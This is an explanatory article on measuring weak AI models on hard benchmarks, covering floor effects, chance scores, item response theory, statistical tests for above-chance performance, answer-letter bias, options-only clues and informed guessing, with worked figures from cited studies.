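# Measuring weak AI models on hard tests: floor effects, chance scores and guessing

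## What does it mean for an AI model to score at the floor of a test?

Researchers compare AI models mainly by testing them, usually on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers, and anyone can run it on any model. The score is normally the percentage of items the model gets right. Some benchmarks take their items from school, university or professional exams. Others use programming jobs or mathematics problems that experts wrote for the purpose.

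Like an exam, a benchmark works only over a certain range of ability. A university algebra paper will not show which of two seven-year-olds is better at sums, because both will get almost nothing right. This is a floor effect: scores bunch at the lowest level the test can measure, and differences between weak test takers disappear. A ceiling effect occurs when the items are so easy that strong test takers bunch near full marks. Both are common in AI testing because developers write new benchmarks to challenge the strongest current models. Older and smaller models therefore start at the floor, and the strongest models later improve until they reach the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks no longer reliably separate the leading models.

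### Guessing floors and zero floors

The floor of a test depends on the form of the answer. On a multiple-choice test with one correct option per question, a model that understands nothing can still guess at random. Its guesses will be right on average 50% of the time with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. This average score, called the chance level, is the floor of a multiple-choice test.

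A model can score at chance without guessing randomly. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters A to D, a model that always answers "A" will score 25%, the same as random guessing would on average. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Qwen3 0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 54.8% on a yes/no test by answering Yes nearly every time. It got 99.7% right in one group of items where Yes was correct and 3% in one where No was correct.

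When a model has to produce the answer itself, such as a number or a working program, blind guessing almost never succeeds, so the floor is zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an example using FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, but adding more FrontierMath problems would not have revealed that ability.

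### From floor to ceiling on MMLU

The best-known case of a guessing floor comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), which introduced the benchmark now called MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, which was OpenAI's newest language model at the time. They gave each model up to five solved examples followed by the question, and counted the most probable of the four letters as its answer.

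The model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 25.9%, the one with 6.7 billion scored 24.9%, and the one with 13 billion scored 26.0%. The 13-billion model had nearly five times as many parameters as the 2.7-billion model but scored only 0.1 percentage points higher. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%.

The three smaller models differed in ability, but MMLU was too hard to reveal the differences. Hendrycks and colleagues show that on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the small GPT-3 models started well above chance and improved more steadily with size. Size was not the only factor that mattered. The 60-million-parameter version of UnifiedQA, a model that its developers had trained further on other question-answering data, scored 29.3% on MMLU, although it was a small fraction of the size of the GPT-3 models that scored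 at chance.

A model's average score can also be above the floor when its scores in some subjects are not. The largest GPT-3 averaged 43.9%. It knew a good deal about US foreign policy, where it got 69% of the questions right, but its 26% on college chemistry looks like guessing.

Models have since gone from the floor of MMLU to near its ceiling. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for human experts. Small models have improved too. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 88.8% for its Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU with re-checked answers. That model has about 4 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that scored at chance.

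MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, has ten options per question and was also close to its ceiling by early 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the 15 leading models all scored above 87%, with the best at 91.2%. The same report shows how a ceiling can hide differences between models, since GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one percentage point apart on MMLU and nine apart on MMLU-Pro.

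### Small models on a hard test today

Floor scores now occur with other models and on other tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), a Google paper on a family of small models, includes scores for three sizes of the company's earlier Gemma 3. The table shows their results on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that require the model to work out a number.

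| Gemma 3 model | GPQA Diamond (chance 25%) | MMLU-Pro (chance about 10%) | GSM8K (floor at zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 19.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 1 billion parameters | 14.1% | 13.2% | 35.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 24.7% | 40.9% | 84.0% |

The gap between the smallest and largest of the three models is very large on the word problems but only five points on GPQA Diamond, where the smallest model outscores the middle one. Someone who saw only the GPQA Diamond scores would rank those two models in the wrong order and suspect that the third was guessing.

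Several of these scores are below chance. In Epoch AI's explanation of similar scores in its own data, a model gets no points for an item if it does not write its choice in the required form. This could also explain the smallest Gemma's 1.3% on MMLU-Pro, where random guesses in the right format would have earned about 10%. The GPT-3 models of 2020 could not lose points this way, because the scoring only compared the probabilities they assigned to four letters. How far below chance a model can score therefore depends on how strictly the testers mark.

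Much larger models can also score at the guessing floor. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives GPQA Diamond scores for its models before post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The models with 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters scored 15.0%, 25.4% and 24.3%. Going from 12 billion to 27 billion parameters made no visible difference, as with GPT-3 five years earlier. Other models of roughly this size can score well above the floor. Qwen lists 71.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters.

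### The S-shaped curve

All these cases fit one picture, which comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that specialists in human testing developed for exams. The theory places test takers and items on one common scale. A test taker's position on it is its ability, an item's position is its difficulty, and the distance between them fixes the probability P of a correct answer:

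P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. P approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. The curve of P against ability is roughly S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The number a is the item's discrimination, and a larger a makes the middle steeper.

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit, and some rearranging gives

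ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(ability − difficulty)

The right-hand side is therefore a distance in logits. If a is 1, ability and difficulty are themselves in logits.

| Ability minus difficulty, in logits (a = 1) | Odds of success | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | about 1 to 55 | 2% |
| −2 | about 1 to 7 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | about 7 to 1 | 88% |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter that applies this theory to AI, explains that if all items have the same discrimination, the ratio of two models' odds of success doesn't depend on an item's difficulty. When the discrimination, *a*, is 1, a model one logit above another has about 2.7 times its odds of success on every item. This makes the scale useful because a given difference in ability has the same meaning anywhere on it, as with degrees Celsius, although the zero point is arbitrary in both cases.

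The same property explains the flat stretch. Multiplying even odds by 2.7 raises the probability from 50% to about 73%, but multiplying odds of 1 to 400 by 2.7 raises it only from about 0.25% to 0.67%.

Four models whose abilities are 6, 4, 2 and 0 logits below the difficulty of a test with 100 equally hard items would be expected to answer about 0.2, 1.8, 12 and 50 items correctly. Although each model is two logits above the previous one, the expected score rises by fewer than two items from the first model to the second and by 38 from the third to the fourth. If the items had four options and the models guessed blindly whenever they did not know the answer, the two weakest would score about 25% and 26%.

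The problem is clearer when we use the formula to estimate ability from a score. With a at 1, a rise in the score from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 logits to the estimate. A rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.7 logits, more than seventeen times as much, so a single lucky answer can change the estimate greatly. At exactly 0% the formula has no finite solution, because any sufficiently low ability fits. Models that guess on a four-option test score about 25%, and the formula gives them all an ability of about −1.1 logits, however weak they are. The three-parameter model extends the formula to address this last problem by raising the bottom of the curve from zero to the success rate of guessing.

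Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, with the score in place of P. They reason that a score should rise roughly in line with capability, except where the benchmark is so hard or so easy that the score sticks at 0% or 100%, and an S-curve joins those stretches smoothly. The slope depends on how widely the items vary in difficulty. If the items are all about equally hard, the curve is steep and the benchmark separates models sharply, but only within a narrow band of capability. A benchmark with a wide mix of items has a gentler slope and covers a larger range. Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index uses such curves to combine many benchmarks into one number per model, notes that near 0% and 100%, a wide range of capability corresponds to similar scores.

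When models score at the floor, both their ability and the test's difficulty are uncertain. If nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Why weak models need a place on the scale

Someone choosing a model to use today can ignore every model that scores at the floor, but these weak models matter to people who study how AI changes.

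Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated that the capability of the leading models had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. No single benchmark could have covered the whole period, because any one test is either too hard for the oldest models or too easy for the newest. The estimated rate depends on how capable the early models appear, so if guessing makes them look more capable than they were, the estimate will be too low.

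Studying the effect of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, also requires measuring weak models. To find out how much a model improves with ten times the compute, a researcher has to compare models trained with little compute and models trained with a lot, and those trained with little are usually weak. Ho and colleagues also use their scale to estimate how fast algorithms improve, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. This estimate requires small recent models and large older ones to be comparable.

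Developers can't afford to repeat a full-size training run for every choice of data or design, so they compare the options on small models first and use the best one in the large run. This works only if the test can detect differences between small models. When two versions both perform at chance, one may score higher only by luck.

Floor scores also make it hard to forecast the performance of larger models from smaller ones. Ho and colleagues, citing earlier work by Owen, say that future performance is especially hard to predict before scores reach the steep part of the curve. In the GPT-3 results of 2020, the three smaller models scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, while the next size up scored 43.9%. A developer who had trained and tested only the three smaller models could not have predicted that jump from their scores.

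## How much can a score near chance, or of zero, reveal?

The three smaller GPT-3 models all scored within about a point of 25% on MMLU. Whether this means they knew nothing depends on how far luck can move a score, which depends mostly on the number of questions. GPQA Diamond is a good worked example because it is short. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 198 four-option questions from a larger set of 448. The test's makers kept only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

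### How far luck can move a score

The number of items that a random guesser gets right follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a weighted coin. The average score is 25%, and the typical distance from that average, the standard error, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

where n is the number of items. For 198 items this is 3.1 percentage points. About 95% of random guessers will land within two standard errors of the average, between 19% and 31%.

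The 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models scored 25.4% and 24.3% before post-training, in the middle of that range. The 1-billion-parameter model's score of 14.1% is three and a half standard errors below chance. That is far too low to be bad luck, so something else must have lowered it, such as answers in the wrong format.

A binomial test provides a rule for this. By convention, a model beats chance if a random guesser would score at least as well less than 5% of the time. The test is one-sided, since only high scores count as evidence of knowledge. On 198 items, a model needs at least 61 correct answers (30.8%) to pass. Shorter tests require a larger margin above chance. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), which tests language understanding in Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, has 114 items with three possible answers each, and a model needs 47 correct (41.2%) to pass, eight points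 above chance.

The same paper includes a control. The task is to judge how two sentences relate, but in some runs the model received only the first, so it should have had to guess. One of six such runs still passed, with 51 correct. That may be due to luck or to some regularity in the sentences. A 5% cut-off passes up to one in 20 pure guessers, so anyone who tests dozens of weak models should expect a few false positives.

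### How much knowledge a test can detect

A model that fails the binomial test may still know something. To say how much, we need an assumption about what the model does, and the simplest is know-or-guess: for each item, the model either knows the answer or picks blindly among all the options. If k is the share of items it knows, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k

Each additional 1% of items that a model can answer without guessing adds only three quarters of a point to its score, because it would have guessed a quarter of those items correctly anyway. Real models also answer some items from partial knowledge, but the formula is good enough to show how large a test has to be.

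The probability that a model with a given k passes the test is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. On 198 items k must be about 10% to reach that (nearer 11% with the exact cut-off of 61). For other values of k, the number of items needed is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / 0.75k]²

where q is the model's true accuracy. The 1.645 comes from the 5% cut-off and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

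| Share of items known (k) | True accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 56 |
| 10% | 32.5% | 220 |
| 5% | 28.75% | 850 |
| 2% | 26.5% | 5,200 |
| 1% | 25.75% | 20,700 |

Halving k roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. Skilled non-experts who spent over half an hour per question with web access scored 34% on the full GPQA set, which corresponds to a k of 12% under know-or-guess. A model with the same k on GPQA Diamond would still fail the binomial test for above-chance performance about one time in seven.

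The test needs this many items mainly because a model can guess correctly. With ten options per item, detecting a k of 2% takes about 1,800 items instead of 5,200. If the model has to produce the answer and blind guesses never succeed, one success is enough, and about 80 items give the model an 80% chance of at least one.

"Not distinguishable from chance" is therefore a much weaker statement than "knows nothing". Suppose a model scores almost exactly 25% on GPQA Diamond. The upper 95% limit on its true accuracy is about 30.4%, which allows a k of 7%, so the model could know the answers to 14 graduate-level science questions and still get this score. *ThinkBench* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored below 25% on GPQA Diamond and 4.9% better on altered versions of the questions, and attributes both results to random guessing. Guessing could well produce that gap, since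 the difference between two guessers' scores on tests of this size has a standard error of 4.4 points, but a model that knew one answer in twenty could also produce it.

Long tests carry the opposite risk. With MMLU's 15,908 questions, the standard error is about 0.34 points, so the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3's score of 26.0% is almost three standard errors above chance, which a binomial test would count as significant. But the implied k is 1.3%, and a model without any relevant knowledge could get the same score by favouring a letter that was correct slightly more often than the others.

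### The best of several prompts needs a higher baseline

The discussion so far assumes that each model takes the test once. But researchers often try several prompts, meaning different instructions or solved examples placed before the question, and report the best score. If a model guessed at random on ten attempts, its best score would usually be above 25%.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed comparing the best score from t prompts with the best score from t random guessers. If F(x) is the probability that one guesser gets at most x items right, the probability that all t do is F(x)^t, from which the expected best score can be calculated. On 198 four-option items, guessers average 25%, with a standard error of 3.08 percentage points. The expected best score of ten guessers is about 1.54 standard errors above that average, or 29.7%. For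 200 guessers it is between 33% and 34%.

Taking the best of ten scores makes false alarms on the binomial test much more common. One random guesser gets 61 or more answers right less than 4% of the time, but the best of ten does so about 32% of the time. Keeping the false-alarm rate near 5% would mean raising the cut-off to about 67 correct answers, a score of 34%.

To see how often this matters, Yauney and Mimno ran six language models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 small tasks from the BIG-bench collection, with one, two or four solved examples in the prompt. For each combination of model, task and number of examples, they tried up to 200 choices of examples and kept the best score. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above chance, but 56 of those (22%) were below the best score expected from as many random guessers as choices tried. These 56 were concentrated in a few tasks, with 12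 each in formal fallacies and language identification and none in several others.

That 22% comes from a deliberately hard setting, with small test sets and models compressed to use less memory. Yauney and Mimno also rechecked other researchers' published results, where the models were mostly stronger or the searches shorter. In three sets of those experiments, only 3.3%, 6.0% and 9.8% of the above-chance results fell below the new baseline.

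They then tested how well each baseline predicts results on held-out items. They picked the best prompt on three quarters of a task's items and checked whether it beat chance on the remaining quarter. The ordinary baseline predicted this correctly slightly more often than the higher one (82% against 79%), but the best prompt beat chance on the held-out items in 73% of cases, so a baseline that nearly every prompt clears will usually be right. The higher baseline gave fewer false positives, which matters more to someone deciding whether a weak model has learned anything.

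The calculation assumes that the t guessers are independent, but one model's scores on ten prompts are not. If the model gives many of the same answers whatever the prompt, its ten scores will be close together and the best will exceed the average by less than 1.54 standard errors, so the higher baseline will be too strict. The baseline is also hard to apply to other people's results. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 conference papers and found three that reported the best score over several prompts. Only one of those three reported how many times the test items had been used.

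More recent work on the same problem corrects the top score rather than the baseline. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that ranking models by noisy scores inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks. Among equally good models, scores at the bottom of a ranking are also too low, so a group of models that all guess will seem to have a best and a worst member.

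Small test sets make the inflation much larger. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly revise an AI system and keep the changes that score best. Gains were overstated by an average of 10.8 points when changes were selected on 16 items, and by 1.8 points when they were selected on 256. The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another, where the ordinary 25% baseline applies again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, base their correction on repeated splits of this kind.

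### What a zero allows

A score of zero on a test where the model must produce the answer is consistent with a range of true success rates, even though it has none of the noise that guessing adds to multiple-choice scores. If a model's true success rate is r, the probability that it fails n tasks in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest r for which this probability is at least 5%, which is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

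*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists benchmark sizes, and the table applies the exact formula to some of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest true success rate compatible with a zero (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15 | 18% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering) | 75 | 3.9% |
| FrontierMath | about 300 | 1.0% |
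| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 500 | 0.6% |

A zero on 15 AIME problems is thus compatible with a model that solves one such problem in six. Rates below the bound can easily go unnoticed. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that it takes 299 straight failures to support a claim of "below 1%", and a model with a true rate of 0.5% will produce such a run about 22% of the time.

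Error bars can hide this uncertainty. The usual formula for the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero, so a program using it will print 0% ± 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely. For 0 out of 300, both give an upper limit of about 1.2 or 1.3%. These limits are slightly above the 1% in the table because the intervals are two-sided and allow only 2.5% for error at the upper end.

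A score of zero is a bigger problem on the logit scale, where it has no finite value. The logit of a 1% success rate is −4.6 and that of 0.1% is −6.9, and the logit falls without limit as the rate approaches zero.

When a model fails every task, any finite estimate of its ability has to come from something other than the data. Usually this is a prior, which is an assumption made before the test about which abilities are plausible, or a penalty on extreme values, which has the same effect. If a model fails 300 tasks, all of difficulty 0, and the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the most probable ability is about −4.2. With a standard deviation of 3 logits, it is about −6.1. The difference of almost two logits comes entirely from the analyst's choice of prior.

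A prior can be based on the scores of similar AI models. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, offers software for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The software fits hierarchical statistical models, in which each estimate draws on related results. If similar AI models have scored above zero, their scores can help set a sensible range for the one that scored zero. The estimate then depends on the AI models really being similar, and a score of zero can't show whether they are.

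### Asking each item many times

Testers can also collect more data by running the same items again. Epoch AI, for instance, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. How much this helps depends on where the noise comes from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a score, which is its standard error squared, into two parts. One comes from the choice of items, since some suit the model better than others. The other comes from the model answering the same item differently on different tries. With n items and K answers to each,

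variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

Collecting more answers per item reduces only the within-item part of the variance. In Miller's example, where the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that part is two thirds of the total, so extra answers can't remove more than that. Two answers per item remove a third of the total variance, and six remove five ninths.

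A weak model's variance can lie entirely within items or entirely between them. If a model guesses at random on each run, it has a 25% chance on every item. Its variance is then all within items, and averaging 16 runs cuts the standard error on GPQA Diamond from 3.1 points to 0.8. A model that always answers "A" gets the same score on every run, so repeating the test leaves its standard error at 3.1.

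Confusing the two cases produces false discoveries. If "A" is correct on 58 of the 198 items, a model that always answers "A" scores 29.3% in every run. An analyst who treated the 3,168 answers as independent would place that score more than five standard errors above chance, but a random shuffle of the options makes "A" correct on at least 58 items about one time in ten.

Repeating a test can also show which items a model can answer without guessing. A model that guesses anew each time has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a four-option item right ten times out of ten. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to argue for counting only consistent answers. But a model that always answers "A" is also perfectly consistent, and it will pass on about a quarter of the items.

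The baseline therefore has to fit the rule for passing. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times. With their standard prompt, it got about 30% of the questions right all 100 times, which was not significantly above 25%. It got about 47% right at least 51 times, which was significantly above 25%. A baseline of 25% is correct for a guesser that gives the same answer to a question every time, but one that guesses anew each time would pass almost no questions under either rule. GPT-4o was somewhere in between, since many of its answers varied even though the researchers had set its randomness to the minimum. The finding that it did no better than chance under the strict rule is therefore doubtful.

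When a model scores zero on a task, repeated runs help separate tasks it sometimes solves from those it seems unable to solve. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run, 35 in only some runs, and 83 in none. For any single task, eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31% per attempt, but few of the 83 can be close to that limit, or the agent would have solved some of them.

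Running the same tasks more times lowers the upper bound on a model's average success rate for those tasks, but barely changes it for the wider pool they came from. If a model fails 300 tasks 16 times each, the bound for those tasks drops from 1% after one attempt each to about 0.06%, while the bound for the pool stays near 1%. A model that always solves 1% of the pool's tasks and never solves the rest has a 5% chance of failing all 300, however many times it tries each one.

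## What does a weak model do when it does not know the answer?

The know-or-guess formula assumes that a model picks evenly among the options whenever it doesn't know the answer, but real models often don't. Many favour one letter, which can raise or lower the score. Some use clues in the wording of the options, which raises it. Some choose plausible wrong answers or reply in a form that the marking program cannot read, which lowers it. The real floor of a four-option test can therefore be well above or below 25%.

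### A favourite letter

*A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) tested 26 small open models on a simple task, judging whether each of 885 claims was true. The options were Yes, No, Unsure and Prefer not to answer, lettered A to D. Thirteen models answered "A" nearly every time, although Yes was correct for only about 17% of the claims. When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, 11 of the 13 still answered "A", whichever option it now stood for.

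Newer models also favor some answer letters over others. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. In one experiment, the models saw only the answer options. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, chose A on 92% of the items. Among Mistral's models, Ministral 8B chose A on only 2%, and Pixtral Large chose B on 46%.

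What a habit earns depends on where the correct answers are. If q is the share of items on which a model picks a given position, and g is the share of items with the correct answer there, the habit's expected score is

q_A g_A + q_B g_B + q_C g_C + q_D g_D

A model that always answers "A" scores the share of items keyed A. That share was 29.0% in the 8,128 items that Ovcharov used for this experiment. Llama's answering habit alone would be expected to score 28.7%, and Llama actually scored 29.2%. With this many items, 29.2% is more than eight standard errors above 25%, so a binomial test would have appeared to give overwhelming evidence of knowledge.

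### Shuffling the options

If the correct answer appears equally often in each position, every g is 25% and the formula gives 25% for any habit. A random shuffle achieves this only on average, so a short test can still have too many correct answers under A. The tester can make the balance exact by asking each question four times and moving the options along one place each time, so that the correct answer appears once under each letter. A model that always answers "A" then gets exactly one of the four right.

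*MMBench* (2023), a test for models that handle images, introduced a stricter rule called CircularEval, which rotates the answer options and credits an item only if the model answers correctly in every rotation. A model that always answers "A" scores zero under this rule. If a model picks letters without regard to content, its chance of being right in all four rotations of a four-option item is q_A × q_B × q_C × q_D, where q_A is the share of its picks that are "A", and so on. This chance is highest when the four shares are equal, at (1/4)⁴ or about 0.4%. *WOVEN* (2026) gives this bound and notes that with two options the maximum is still 25%.

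The bound does not hold for a model that chooses an option by its content without knowing the answer. A model that always picked the longest option would pick the same one however the options were ordered, and it would be right 27.8% of the time on the Ukrainian exam.

The strict rule also lowers weak models' scores sharply. *DivLogicEval* (2025), a test of logical reasoning, reports that accuracy fell from 32.4% under ordinary scoring to 8.0% under the strict rule. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) found a drop from 56.0% to 34.0% on questions about videos, and argues that the gap measures robustness rather than capability. The rule also lowers the guessing floor from 25% to near zero, where weak models' scores bunch together again. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) averages over the rotations instead, partly to avoid such a low chance level. Averaging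 seems better for comparing weak models, since it cancels the letter habit but still gives credit to a model that is right in three orders out of four.

Rotating the answer options also gives some idea of what a model does not know. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 59.1%, changed its answer at least once on 54.7% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did so on 20.3%. In *Maya a1* (2026), a base model averaged 41.6% on the items where its answer changed with the order and 78.6% on the rest, so option order seems to matter most when a model is unsure. Finding these unstable items takes several orders, since with five options, two random orders exposed 56% of them and four exposed 92%.

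### Clues in the options

Shuffling the answer options doesn't remove clues in their wording. Researchers look for these clues by hiding the question and checking whether a model can still pick the correct answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) did this with four open models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model significantly beat a baseline that always gave the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal which answers are correct. Larger versions of Llama 2 did better than smaller ones. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results, because the models did little or no better than the baseline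 when they saw the question with blank options, where memorisation could only have helped them recall the letter.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On items it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which lowered the chance score but seems to have added clues to the correct answer. Without the training, Qwen3-4B still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice chance. This figure is more relevant to ordinary testing.

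Small models can score above chance on Ovcharov's exam by using clues in the answer options. Ovcharov showed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's options in eight random orders, without the question, and it was right 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas blind guessing would be expected to do this on fewer than one item in the whole exam. Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku had got right at least five times and tested other models on both groups. Without seeing the questions, Ministral 8B got 54.0% right on a sample of the removed items and 23.9% on the remaining items. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 34% for the whole exam, nine points above the nominal floor.

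Many of the wrong options don't read like real law. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". Ovcharov found no such clues in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams whose options only refer to statements in the question, such as "i and iii". With the question hidden, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on LEXam, whereas GPT-5.6 had scored 51.5% on the Ukrainian items that remained after the filtering.

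A high score from the options alone can also reflect real skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models without showing them the question, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers also read a sample of the models' written reasoning, which sometimes included attempts to work out the missing question. On ARC, the reconstructed question matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly, but in only 9% where it answered incorrectly. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing benchmarks, therefore flags an item only if models can solve it from the options but fail to reconstruct the question.

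A model that can use clues in the answer options may not do so when it also sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to check this and found no sign that 12 models relied on the options alone when they could also see the question. The options-only score may therefore overstate how much these clues add to an ordinary score.

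### Informed guessing in people

People also guess with partial information. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Modeling person guessing as a random effect*, distinguish random guessing from ability-based guessing, in which more able examinees rule out implausible options and so guess more accurately. On a four-option question, someone who rules out one wrong option has a 33% chance of guessing correctly, and someone who rules out two has a 50% chance. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) mentions another trick exam takers use, which is to choose an "umbrella" option that covers all the options known to be correct.

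Ordinary marking doesn't show this partial knowledge, because a lucky guess and an informed one earn the same point. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) uses a method from school testing that reveals more of it. The test taker names every option it thinks is wrong, and its score is the share of wrong options it eliminates, or zero if it eliminates the correct one. Of the 31 AI models tested, weaker open ones such as Llama 3.1 often avoided eliminating options, so a low score may reflect caution as well as lack of knowledge.

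### How a little knowledge can be worse than none

Ruling out wrong options raises a test taker's score only if they then choose correctly often enough among the rest. Suppose a question has two absurd options, a common misconception and the correct answer. A test taker who knows nothing and guesses at random will be right 25% of the time. One who rejects the absurd options but then chooses the misconception four times out of five will be right only 20% of the time.

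The know-or-guess formula can include this. Let k be the share of items a model knows and m the share on which it falls for a tempting wrong answer. If it guesses evenly on the rest,

accuracy = k + (1 − k − m)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k − 0.25m

On a four-option test, a model could score 25%, the same as chance, if it knows 10% of the answers, falls for tempting wrong answers on another 30%, and guesses at random on the rest. Compared with guessing, knowing an answer gains three-quarters of a point on average and falling for a wrong one loses a quarter, so three tempting wrong answers cancel one known answer.

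Skilled non-experts score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, three points below chance. The formula gives that score if they knew none of the answers and fell for a wrong one on 12% of the questions, or if they knew 5% and fell for a wrong one on 27%.

But the way the test's makers chose the questions also lowers this score. Non-experts scored 34% on the full GPQA set, which includes questions that most of them got right. Diamond excludes those questions. This selection can push a score below chance even if no wrong answer is tempting. Suppose three people guess blindly on a large set of four-option questions, and the test's makers keep only the questions that at most one of them got right. Those three will average 16.7% on the remaining questions, while a new guesser will average 25%. To the extent that the 22% is based on the same answers that decided which questions to keep, it exaggerates how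 often non-experts fall for wrong answers.

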